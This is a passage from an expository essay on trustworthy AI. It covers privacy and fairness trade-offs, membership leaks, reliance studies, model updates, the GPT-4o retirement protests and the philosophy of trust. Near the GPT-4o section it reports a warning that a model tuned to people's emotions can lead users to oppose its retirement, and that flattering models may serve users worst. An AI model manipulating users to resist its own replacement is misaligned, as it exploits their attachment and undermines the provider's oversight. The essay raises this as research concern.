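Each batch of 256 examples contained only two or three eights. Without clipping, their average gradient had a size of about 12 early in training, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping every gradient to a size of 1 therefore shrank the gradients for eights most, and the noise could then overwhelm what was left. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on eights was still 93%.

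Small groups don't always lose more accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that the minority did not consistently lose more on two datasets about people, and suggests that the model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data all matter. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), a private training method called PATE produced smaller differences between groups at similar levels of privacy, but small groups did lose more in tests on X-rays and on predicting deaths.

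There is also a theorem behind it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a training method memorises a record's correct answer as

P(model gets the record right after training with it) − P(model gets it right after training without it)

Suppose only one of a hospital's 50,000 training records shows a certain combination of symptoms. The patient may belong to a group that makes up 1 in 50,000 patients, in which case the model should learn from her record. Or she may be so unusual that her record will never help anyone else. It is impossible to tell which from a single record. If rare groups together make up a large share of patients, a model has to memorise all such records to get close to the best possible accuracy.

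In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds of case, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47 ÷ 50,000 to its error rate on new cases. If there are ten possible answers and the model guesses, it gets nine in ten wrong, so the extra error is

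0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07

The error rate rises from about 15%, the lowest possible, to 22%. A small epsilon keeps the two probabilities in the definition close, which rules out this kind of memorisation.

The theorem assumes that the other records don't reveal the right answer for the rare case. A hospital can sometimes change that by pooling data with other hospitals. With a hundred similar patients, a private model can learn the pattern without depending on any one of them. But where rare cases stay rare, privacy may reduce accuracy even more than Feldman's example suggests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of familiar features.

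### Leaks from robust training and explanations

Robust training can make it easier to find out whose records a model learned from. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six robust training methods, and all of them made membership inference more successful.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest why adversarial training can make it easier to tell which pictures a model was trained on. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 93.5% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of new ones. On an equal mix of the two, someone who guessed "training picture" whenever the model withstood an attack, and "new picture" otherwise, would be right 75% of the time. For the ordinarily trained model, guessing "training picture" whenever its answer was correct would work only 53% of the time.

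This conflict depends on the method. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to a model trained on pictures of house numbers. The difference in robustness between training pictures and new ones fell from 26 points to 6, while ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack improved. The smaller difference should also make the simple guessing attack less successful, but they didn't test this.

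Explanations can also leak membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found this leak in explanations based on gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the output. Showing the training examples that most influenced an output exposes more, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a direct breach of privacy. The same review notes that explanations made by altering the inputs and watching the output resist membership inference better, but may be less faithful. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier attacks that reconstructed a person's inputs from Shapley values, so an explanation may reveal part of the patient's record even when the record isn't attached.

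*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) examines differentially private training as a remedy. The privacy guarantee extends to any explanation that depends only on the finished model and the new patient's record, because such an explanation can't reveal more about the training data than the model itself does. The guarantee protects only the training data, and it doesn't cover explanations that look up the original records. A hospital could tell a nurse that low blood pressure raised a patient's score, but showing her the most similar former patient would disclose that person's record, regardless of the epsilon used in training.

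### Private training and repeatable answers

Differential privacy requires randomness, while reliability often requires the same answer to the same question. A model can meet both requirements because they apply at different times. In the private training that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used, the program adds noise while it adjusts the model's parameters, which are fixed once training ends. A nurse who enters the same record twice can therefore get the same result both times.

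Retraining on the same data with fresh noise to protect privacy would produce a different model. Publishing the random seed would let outsiders repeat the training exactly, but it would also let an attacker recalculate the noise and remove its protection. An auditor who wants to reproduce the training therefore needs confidential access to the seed.

Adding noise to a system's answers to protect privacy makes them harder to reproduce. If a database adds fresh noise every time someone asks how many patients have a certain disease, the average of 100 answers has only a tenth of the noise, so each answer has to count against the privacy budget. The database can avoid this by storing its first answer and repeating it, which reveals nothing more about the patients and keeps the output consistent.

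### When one requirement helps another

Limiting the influence of single records also limits overfitting, which is when a model does much better on its training data than on new cases. Ignoring the small δ, differential privacy implies that, on average,

error rate on new cases ≤ e^ε × error rate on training cases

If a model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1 is wrong on 20% of new cases, it must be wrong on at least 7.4% of its training cases, so it can't have memorised them all. Feldman notes that in practice the two error rates are very close. This makes training results a better guide to performance on new cases, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. In one comparison he cites, accuracy at recognising house numbers was 82.7% with private training and 92.8% with ordinary training.

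Robustness can help with transparency. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels with the most influence on an image model's output matched the visible features of the object better in robust models than in ordinary ones.

### Requirements as demands for invariance

Binkyte and colleagues use invariance to give a single explanation of these conflicts. They treat each requirement as a demand that something about the model stay the same when something else changes.

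| Requirement | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The surroundings, such as the hospital | Performance |
| Privacy | One person's data in the training set | The behaviour of the trained model, approximately |
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age | The decision |
| Explainability | Irrelevant inputs | The output, which should still respond predictably to relevant inputs |

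On this account, a conflict arises when a model has to ignore a piece of information for one purpose and use it for another. A model that ignored everything connected with age, for example, would also lose legitimate medical information. Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers generally can't tell from data alone which connections to keep, and that they need causal knowledge, usually as a graph of what affects what.

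The researchers illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients in three hospitals and a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, which the model may use. Age also affects readmission directly and through insurance type, and the researchers count both of these effects as unfair. Each hospital's policies affect readmission, but its equipment also leaves a mark on images that has no effect on patients.

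The researchers compared five methods. One used all the patient data without correction, one added noise to every input, and one penalised differences between age groups. The fourth was a causal model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital. The fifth combined partial causal knowledge with training on extra simulated hospitals. The causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the fifth method was the most robust in a hospital left out of training.

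The simulation favours the causal model, as Binkyte and colleagues partly acknowledge. The explainability score measures reliance on approved inputs, so a model with no other inputs automatically gets the maximum score. "Privacy" here means that an attacker has trouble inferring a patient's insurance type, which is different from differential privacy. Only the causal model received the hospital as a direct input, which probably explains some of its lead in accuracy. It drops age and insurance, and this should make its predictions worse because both affect readmission in the simulated data.

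The most serious objection is that developers rarely know the true causal graph, which the simulation gave to the causal model. In a real hospital, insurance type might determine whether patients can afford follow-up care, and a model that ignored it would miss a danger to them. Experts may draw different graphs, and the data may fit several of them. Binkyte and colleagues reply that partial knowledge and varied training data can still help, but they concede that this fails if every training hospital shares the same misleading pattern. Even a correct graph can't settle whether using insurance type would be fair.

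Even complete causal knowledge wouldn't remove every conflict, because the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers all possible models, including one whose designer knows exactly how the data arise. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions can't be resolved. Causal knowledge seems most useful where a model relies on a shortcut it doesn't need.

### Combined trust scores

Improving a system on one requirement can make it worse on another, so buyers may want a single score that shows whether a system is better overall. Suppose a hospital scores two risk models from 0 to 1 on each requirement and considers any score below 0.70 unacceptable.

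| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Privacy | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Transparency | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Model A has the higher average although its privacy is far below the minimum. With four equally weighted requirements, a system could score 0 on one and still average 0.75. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises low values more. It ranks model B first, 0.78 to 0.71, but model A would still pass an overall threshold of 0.70.

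The average also depends on how each result is converted into a number between 0 and 1. There is no natural way to compare an epsilon of 2 with a well-written set of instructions, and a slightly more generous privacy scale could change which of two systems scores higher. Similarly, Bunzel reports ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack separately because the trade-off between them has two dimensions. Binkyte and colleagues also want evaluations to measure several objectives together and show the trade-offs.

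Separate minimums would reject model A, but they also have drawbacks. A system that scores 0.69 on one requirement fails, even if it is excellent on the others. Each extra test also gives a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 66% of the time.

The minimums may also be impossible to meet together. In the example constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, no model could meet minimums of 96% ordinary accuracy and 80% accuracy under attack, because a model with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack. Whoever sets the minimums should check that some system can meet them all. If none can, the hospital must either lower a minimum and explain its choice, or do without the system. An average is still useful for choosing among systems that meet every minimum.

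## Stable outputs and user reliance

Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is acting on a system's output, so measuring one does not measure the other. A nurse may distrust the hospital's risk model but still call a doctor at every alarm because the ward's rules require it, while a colleague who thinks highly of the model may ignore it on a busy night.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. Newer research mostly uses "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". Reliance is a matter of degree. For example, a doctor can use risk scores to decide whom to visit first and still examine everybody. Hardly anyone understands a complex system completely, and Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance where such understanding is impractical.

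Philosophers often use "trust" in a narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Annette Baier's 1986 argument that someone who trusts another person, rather than merely relying on them, risks betrayal and not just disappointment. User studies seldom measure trust in this sense, and instead use questionnaires about whether a system seems competent and reliable.

### How to measure over-reliance and under-reliance

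A researcher who knows the right answers can count two kinds of mistake:

over-reliance = wrong answers the user accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown

under-reliance = right answers the user rejected ÷ all right answers shown

Someone who accepts everything has an under-reliance of 0% and an over-reliance of 100%, so neither figure means much without the other.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first observed 16 people answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's initial answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Under-reliance was therefore 3% and over-reliance 69%.

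They then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. Participants did not learn afterwards whether an answer had been right.

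| Theta's response | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Averaged over responses with and without sources, agreement rose from 70% to 79% for right answers and from 73% to 80% for wrong ones. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 50%.

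The absolute figures exaggerate over-reliance. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so many participants would probably have given the wrong answer without any help. Recording each person's own answer first, then counting how often the advice changes it, would better distinguish reliance from agreement. The comparisons between rows don't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned response types to questions.

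### The argument from stability

Developers and buyers often assume that a system with stable outputs is easier to rely on appropriately. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Users predict what a system will do from what it has done before.
2. If its behaviour is stable, the past is a good guide.
3. Users who can predict a system well will follow it when it is right and check it when it is not.

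The airline's two refund agents are equally accurate, but only agent A's users can learn when to step in, because it always fails on the same 10% of requests, while agent B fails on a random 10%. Suppose agent A's failures all involve group bookings. Once the staff notice this, they can catch every error by checking 100 of every 1,000 requests. With agent B, checking 100 requests at random would catch about 10 of the 100 errors.

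### Do users learn from past behaviour?

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper on human–AI teams (not the 2025 image study of the same name), describes experiments in which online workers played a game of spotting defective objects on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

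On average, the workers got better at knowing when to overrule Marvin. One worker, whose Marvin was wrong about every small circle, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that the colour didn't matter.

These workers saw the result of every decision at once. Outside a game, feedback is often late or ambiguous. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, had 16 people do tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with two assistants based on GPT-4. One assistant could look things up in the software's documentation and gave more accurate instructions. The participants didn't notice the difference, and they often followed wrong instructions exactly. They could see that a slide hadn't come out as intended, but they may not have known whether the advice or their own clicking was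 at fault.

Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that users bring expectations from deterministic machines and from human colleagues to generative AI, and that both mislead them. A colleague who can write a good legal brief can surely copy a case number correctly, but a language model that writes a good brief may still get the number wrong.

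People don't always react to errors in proportion, and seeing an algorithm make mistakes can lead them to rely on it too little. In experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, mistakes included, were less willing to use it afterwards, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

Surveys of chatbot users suggest a milder reaction. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about plausible but false answers from ChatGPT. Of those who used language models, 68% said they had encountered false answers. Asked how such answers had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those reporting a significant loss seem to have lost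 trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a false answer.

The survey and the experiments aren't directly comparable, because Ryser and colleagues asked about trust, while Dietvorst's team measured choices. Trust can also stay unchanged either because a user expected mistakes from the start or because the user doesn't care about them. Still, both sets of results support the premise that users draw on a system's past behaviour, provided they notice it. They offer much weaker support for the idea that users draw the right conclusions from it.

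### When is the past a guide?

Stable behaviour helps users only if they can recognise the pattern in a system's errors. In one version of the game, an AI called Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted a certain description and 15% of all the others. The share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50% throughout. When Marvin was wrong only about objects that fitted the description, workers improved steadily, even if it got only 70% of those objects wrong.

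The payoffs may account for part of this result. Even a worker who had worked out the whole pattern would have earned little by accepting advice on the other objects:

0.85 × 4 cents − 0.15 × 16 cents = 1 cent per object

Accepting would have earned 4 cents for each of those objects, since there were no errors among them. But many people might sensibly press the button rather than run a real risk of losing 16 cents to gain 1 cent more. The experiment therefore probably overstates how hard scattered errors are to learn, although they are plausibly harder.

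A deterministic system can still seem random to its users. Suppose a risk model is always wrong about patients with low potassium, and the doctor's screen doesn't show potassium. Two patients may look alike to her, yet the model is right about one and wrong about the other. Showing her the potassium level would let her see the pattern. Fixing the random seed or the order of the arithmetic, as engineers do to make a language model repeat its answers, wouldn't help because the risk model is already deterministic.

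Simple error patterns are easier to learn than complicated ones. Workers earned more when Marvin made errors on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it made them on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also earned less as the number of visible features grew. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate models should therefore prefer the one whose errors it can describe in a sentence, and might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to get such a model.

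An AI system's past behavior is also a poor guide to how it will behave in new conditions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) says that people read consistency as a sign of character because in human adults it often is one. A colleague who has been careful for ten years, for example, will probably be careful in an emergency. The paper argues that an AI agent's consistency instead reflects stable operating conditions and has "no predictive validity" for novel or adversarial ones.

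Good performance often carries over to mildly different data and fails only when the difference is severe, as the comparison of prediction methods on concrete and jet engines showed, so "no" is too strong. Lasser-Chere and colleagues offer a conceptual argument without measurements of their own. But users cannot easily tell a mild change from a severe one, and a long run of good results makes them less likely to ask which it is.

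### Do users check when they should?

Knowing when a system is likely to be wrong doesn't help users who can't or don't check its answers. The button in the game gave a perfect answer immediately, but real checks take time.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, every participant received links to sources for four of the eight questions. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, but they were right more often than those who ignored the links (37% against 24%). The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than this gap suggests.

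Stable outputs can make users less likely to check them. A nurse whose last 200 alarms were genuine has little reason to examine the next one closely, and for most alarms she would be right not to. But her attention drops for every patient, including the unusual one she once had doubts about. Predicting a system well is a different skill from staying alert to its exceptions, and the third premise conflates the two.

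### Contradictions within an answer and between answers

A model can be inconsistent by contradicting itself within an answer or by giving different answers when someone repeats a question. Users experience these two problems very differently. Only the second concerns output stability, because a deterministic model will repeat a self-contradictory answer every time.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of self-contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations they had prepared for wrong answers. In the clearest case, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at roughly half.

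| Wrong answer with | Agreement |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.2% |
| Consistent explanation | 83.3% |
| Self-contradictory explanation | 69.7% |

People agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves, but seven in ten still agreed. The difference is hard to attribute to inconsistency because Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, which the language model produced for only three questions. All three explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer. Participants who divided 213 by 430 may have been responding to the numbers, and would have done so even if Theta hadn't drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

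No explanation for a correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers. Reliance would become more appropriate overall only if people didn't do this.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) studied variation between answers in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. Their 19 participants, nearly all students at one university, each saw GPT-4's output in three conditions: a single answer to a question, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with their similarities highlighted in colour. Participants filled in questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the system seemed.

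The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of these. With 19 people spread over four questions, only a very large effect would have shown up, so the result is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers also didn't measure reliance, since they asked people how they felt about the system but didn't record whose advice they took.

The interviews are more informative. Several participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that they were true. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, who had seen the answers disagree, concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. But one participant thought the varied answers showed how much the system knew, and another found them more human.

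### When the answers agree and are wrong

The most serious objection to the argument from stability is that a system can be wrong every time, in which case its users will predict its answers perfectly and still be misled by all of them.

One question used by Swoopes and colleagues illustrates this. Three girls come from different families. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The question asked which girl has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the eldest. A participant who went with the majority would have been wrong. Current models would solve this puzzle easily, but they fail in the same way on harder questions.

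Whether agreement is evidence of truth depends on why the answers agree. Suppose agents A and B answer yes-or-no questions about the airline's refund rules, and a customer asks each of them the same question three times. Agent B makes independent errors 10% of the time. If its three answers agree, the chance that they are right is

0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.729 ÷ 0.730 = 99.9%

Agent A always gives the same answer to the same question, so its three answers agree whether they are right or wrong. The chance that they are right is still 90%. The customer has learned nothing by asking again, but she may well feel as reassured as she would by agent B. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, participants cited getting the same answer repeatedly from ChatGPT as a reason for greater confidence.

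Variation can even alert users to a possible error. One of those participants was trying to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The change made the participant suspicious, and he or she reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. A deterministic model would have repeated its first date if asked the identical question again.

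Stability is still valuable despite this, because a user who deals with thousands of similar requests can learn where agent A fails but not where agent B does. But it suits users who find out whether the outputs were right. The airline's staff do, since customers complain about wrong refunds. Someone who asks a chatbot a single medical question usually doesn't, and a visible disagreement between answers may be her only warning. A provider could offer both stability and a warning by running the question several times in the background, giving one stable answer, and stating how many of the runs agreed. Users would still need to know that the answer can be wrong even when all the runs agree.

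### How a more accurate update can make decisions worse

A model that has been stable for a year may change suddenly when its developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

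Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. She accepts the model's predictions for the elderly patients and reviews the other 800, catching nine in ten of the errors in those.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 50, all on younger patients | 20, all on elderly patients |
| Errors she catches | 45 | 0 |
| Errors that remain | 5 | 20 |

The updated model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but four times as many go uncaught. The update would be an improvement if the doctor were told what it changed. She could then review the predictions for the 200 elderly patients and accept the rest, which would leave only two errors and give her 600 fewer predictions to review.

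Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right wherever the user trusted the old one and it was right. Since a developer can't track what every user has learned, they also propose a score that ignores the user:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, it is 930 ÷ 950, or 98%, overall, but 180 ÷ 200, or 90%, among the elderly patients. A developer who reports only the overall score will miss the damage if the new errors occur in cases that people have stopped checking.

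The researchers tested the idea in the assembly-line game. Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%, at which always accepting its advice earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). Halfway through the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new version erred only on objects the old one had also got wrong. For others, it made errors of a new kind, and this group did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved. Their results recovered as they learned the new pattern, which took a few dozen rounds with instant feedback. A doctor who has to wait a month to learn whether a patient came back would take much longer.

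Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. This is a much bigger step than most commercial updates, so these scores are probably unusually low.

Developers can reduce the problem by making new errors more expensive during training:

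penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × ordinary penalty on cases the old version got right

With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old version handled correctly counts double. In the experiments, compatibility could rise considerably with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it close to 100% made the models noticeably less accurate. Training the new version to imitate the old one is simpler, but it also preserves the old version's mistakes.

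### Update opacity

The doctor could adapt if she knew what had changed. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't say why a new version has changed an output, and it is partly a problem of missing information. Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways it arises. The developer may not have recorded the relevant facts, or may have recorded them in technical documents that a doctor can't access during a shift. The doctor may also have the facts in front of her and not understand them. A new alarm threshold or a redesigned screen can cause the same problem as retraining, because either can change what a score means to her.

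The same thing can happen without any update if two hospitals run copies of a system that have come to behave differently. A doctor who moves from one hospital to the other will expect the second copy to behave like the first.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about changes to an AI system. The provider tracks a profile of the properties that make the system trustworthy and notifies users when one of them changes enough to affect how they should rely on it. Telling users about every change would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject a freeze on updates, because a model that never changes gradually stops fitting its surroundings. They point out that many changes that need no new assessment under the EU's AI Act can still disrupt what users have learned about the system.

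How well this works depends on what the thresholds apply to. A notice that accuracy has risen from 95% to 98% would be true, but it would encourage the doctor to rely on the model even more for the patients it now gets wrong. She needs to know that the model used to make no errors on elderly patients and now gets one in ten of them wrong. To tell her this, the provider has to compare the two versions group by group. It also has to know which groups its users treat differently, and it could find out by asking them.

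### The protests over GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), developers' access to GPT-4o was due to end in February 2026, and the protests resumed.

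*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o hashtag. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% described emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. One person who ran a creative business called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow". These users had spent months learning how to phrase requests and what to expect, and the update made much of that knowledge useless.

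The posts came from only 381 accounts that used the protesters' hashtag, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general. People who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had no reason to post. A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts. Nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the limits of a provider's power to change a model. Others discussed notice periods, how quickly models were retired and whether the replacement was ready.

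The protests are good evidence that users value stability and that some of them build their work on it, but not that GPT-4o gave better answers or that people had relied on it appropriately. Users called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* notes that no published study had tested such claims. It also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The users who most want to keep a model that flatters them may be the ones it serves worst.

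Much of the harm to people's work was avoidable. Lai concludes that how a company handles a change can matter as much as the quality of the new model. A few months' notice, with both versions available, would have let the business owner compare them on real work before switching. Keeping old models running costs money, and a provider may have to withdraw one quickly if it turns out to be dangerous, so users can't expect any model to stay available indefinitely.

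### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Karen Jones, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes, wrote in 1996 that "machinery can be relied on" but that one can trust only things with wills, because only they can have goodwill. Katherine Hawley added in 2014 that misplaced trust warrants a feeling of betrayal. If the risk model misses a patient, the nurse may be dismayed, but it would be odd for her to feel that the model had let her down on purpose. Critics also worry that talk of trustworthy machines makes software seem like a person and draws attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it.

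One reply, from Viehoff (2023), is that people readily speak of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route, or of not trusting a robot to vacuum the flat properly. This shows that "trust" has a broad everyday sense, but not that Baier's distinction is wrong, because people also speak of trusting a rope and don't feel betrayed when it breaks.

Jones's wording is broader than the objection suggests. She counted firms and government bodies as having a will, and she allowed that the agents people trust might be "natural or artificial". An AI agent that pursues a goal for days and adjusts its plans is closer to having a will than a vacuum cleaner is. It is much less clear whether such an agent could have goodwill towards anybody, and a record of reliable behaviour wouldn't settle that question.

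A third reply is that the trust is placed in the people behind the system. If a supplier hides failed tests from a hospital, the supplier has betrayed the hospital in the full sense. Some of the GPT-4o protesters made the same distinction between the system and the people behind it. One post in Lai's collection asked people not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy".

The objection that trustworthiness requires a will barely affects the technical requirements. If a system counts as trustworthy when someone can show that it meets the justified expectations of the people it affects, it doesn't need a will, and even a bridge could qualify. "Reliable enough to depend on" would be more exact, and those who dislike the word "trustworthy" can substitute that phrase without changing any tests. The two ideas are also related, since most philosophers, according to the Stanford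 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider trust a kind of reliance with something added.

The distinction matters more after something goes wrong. The nurse can stop relying on the model without anyone's help, but only the supplier and the hospital can explain the failure, apologise to the patient or pay compensation.
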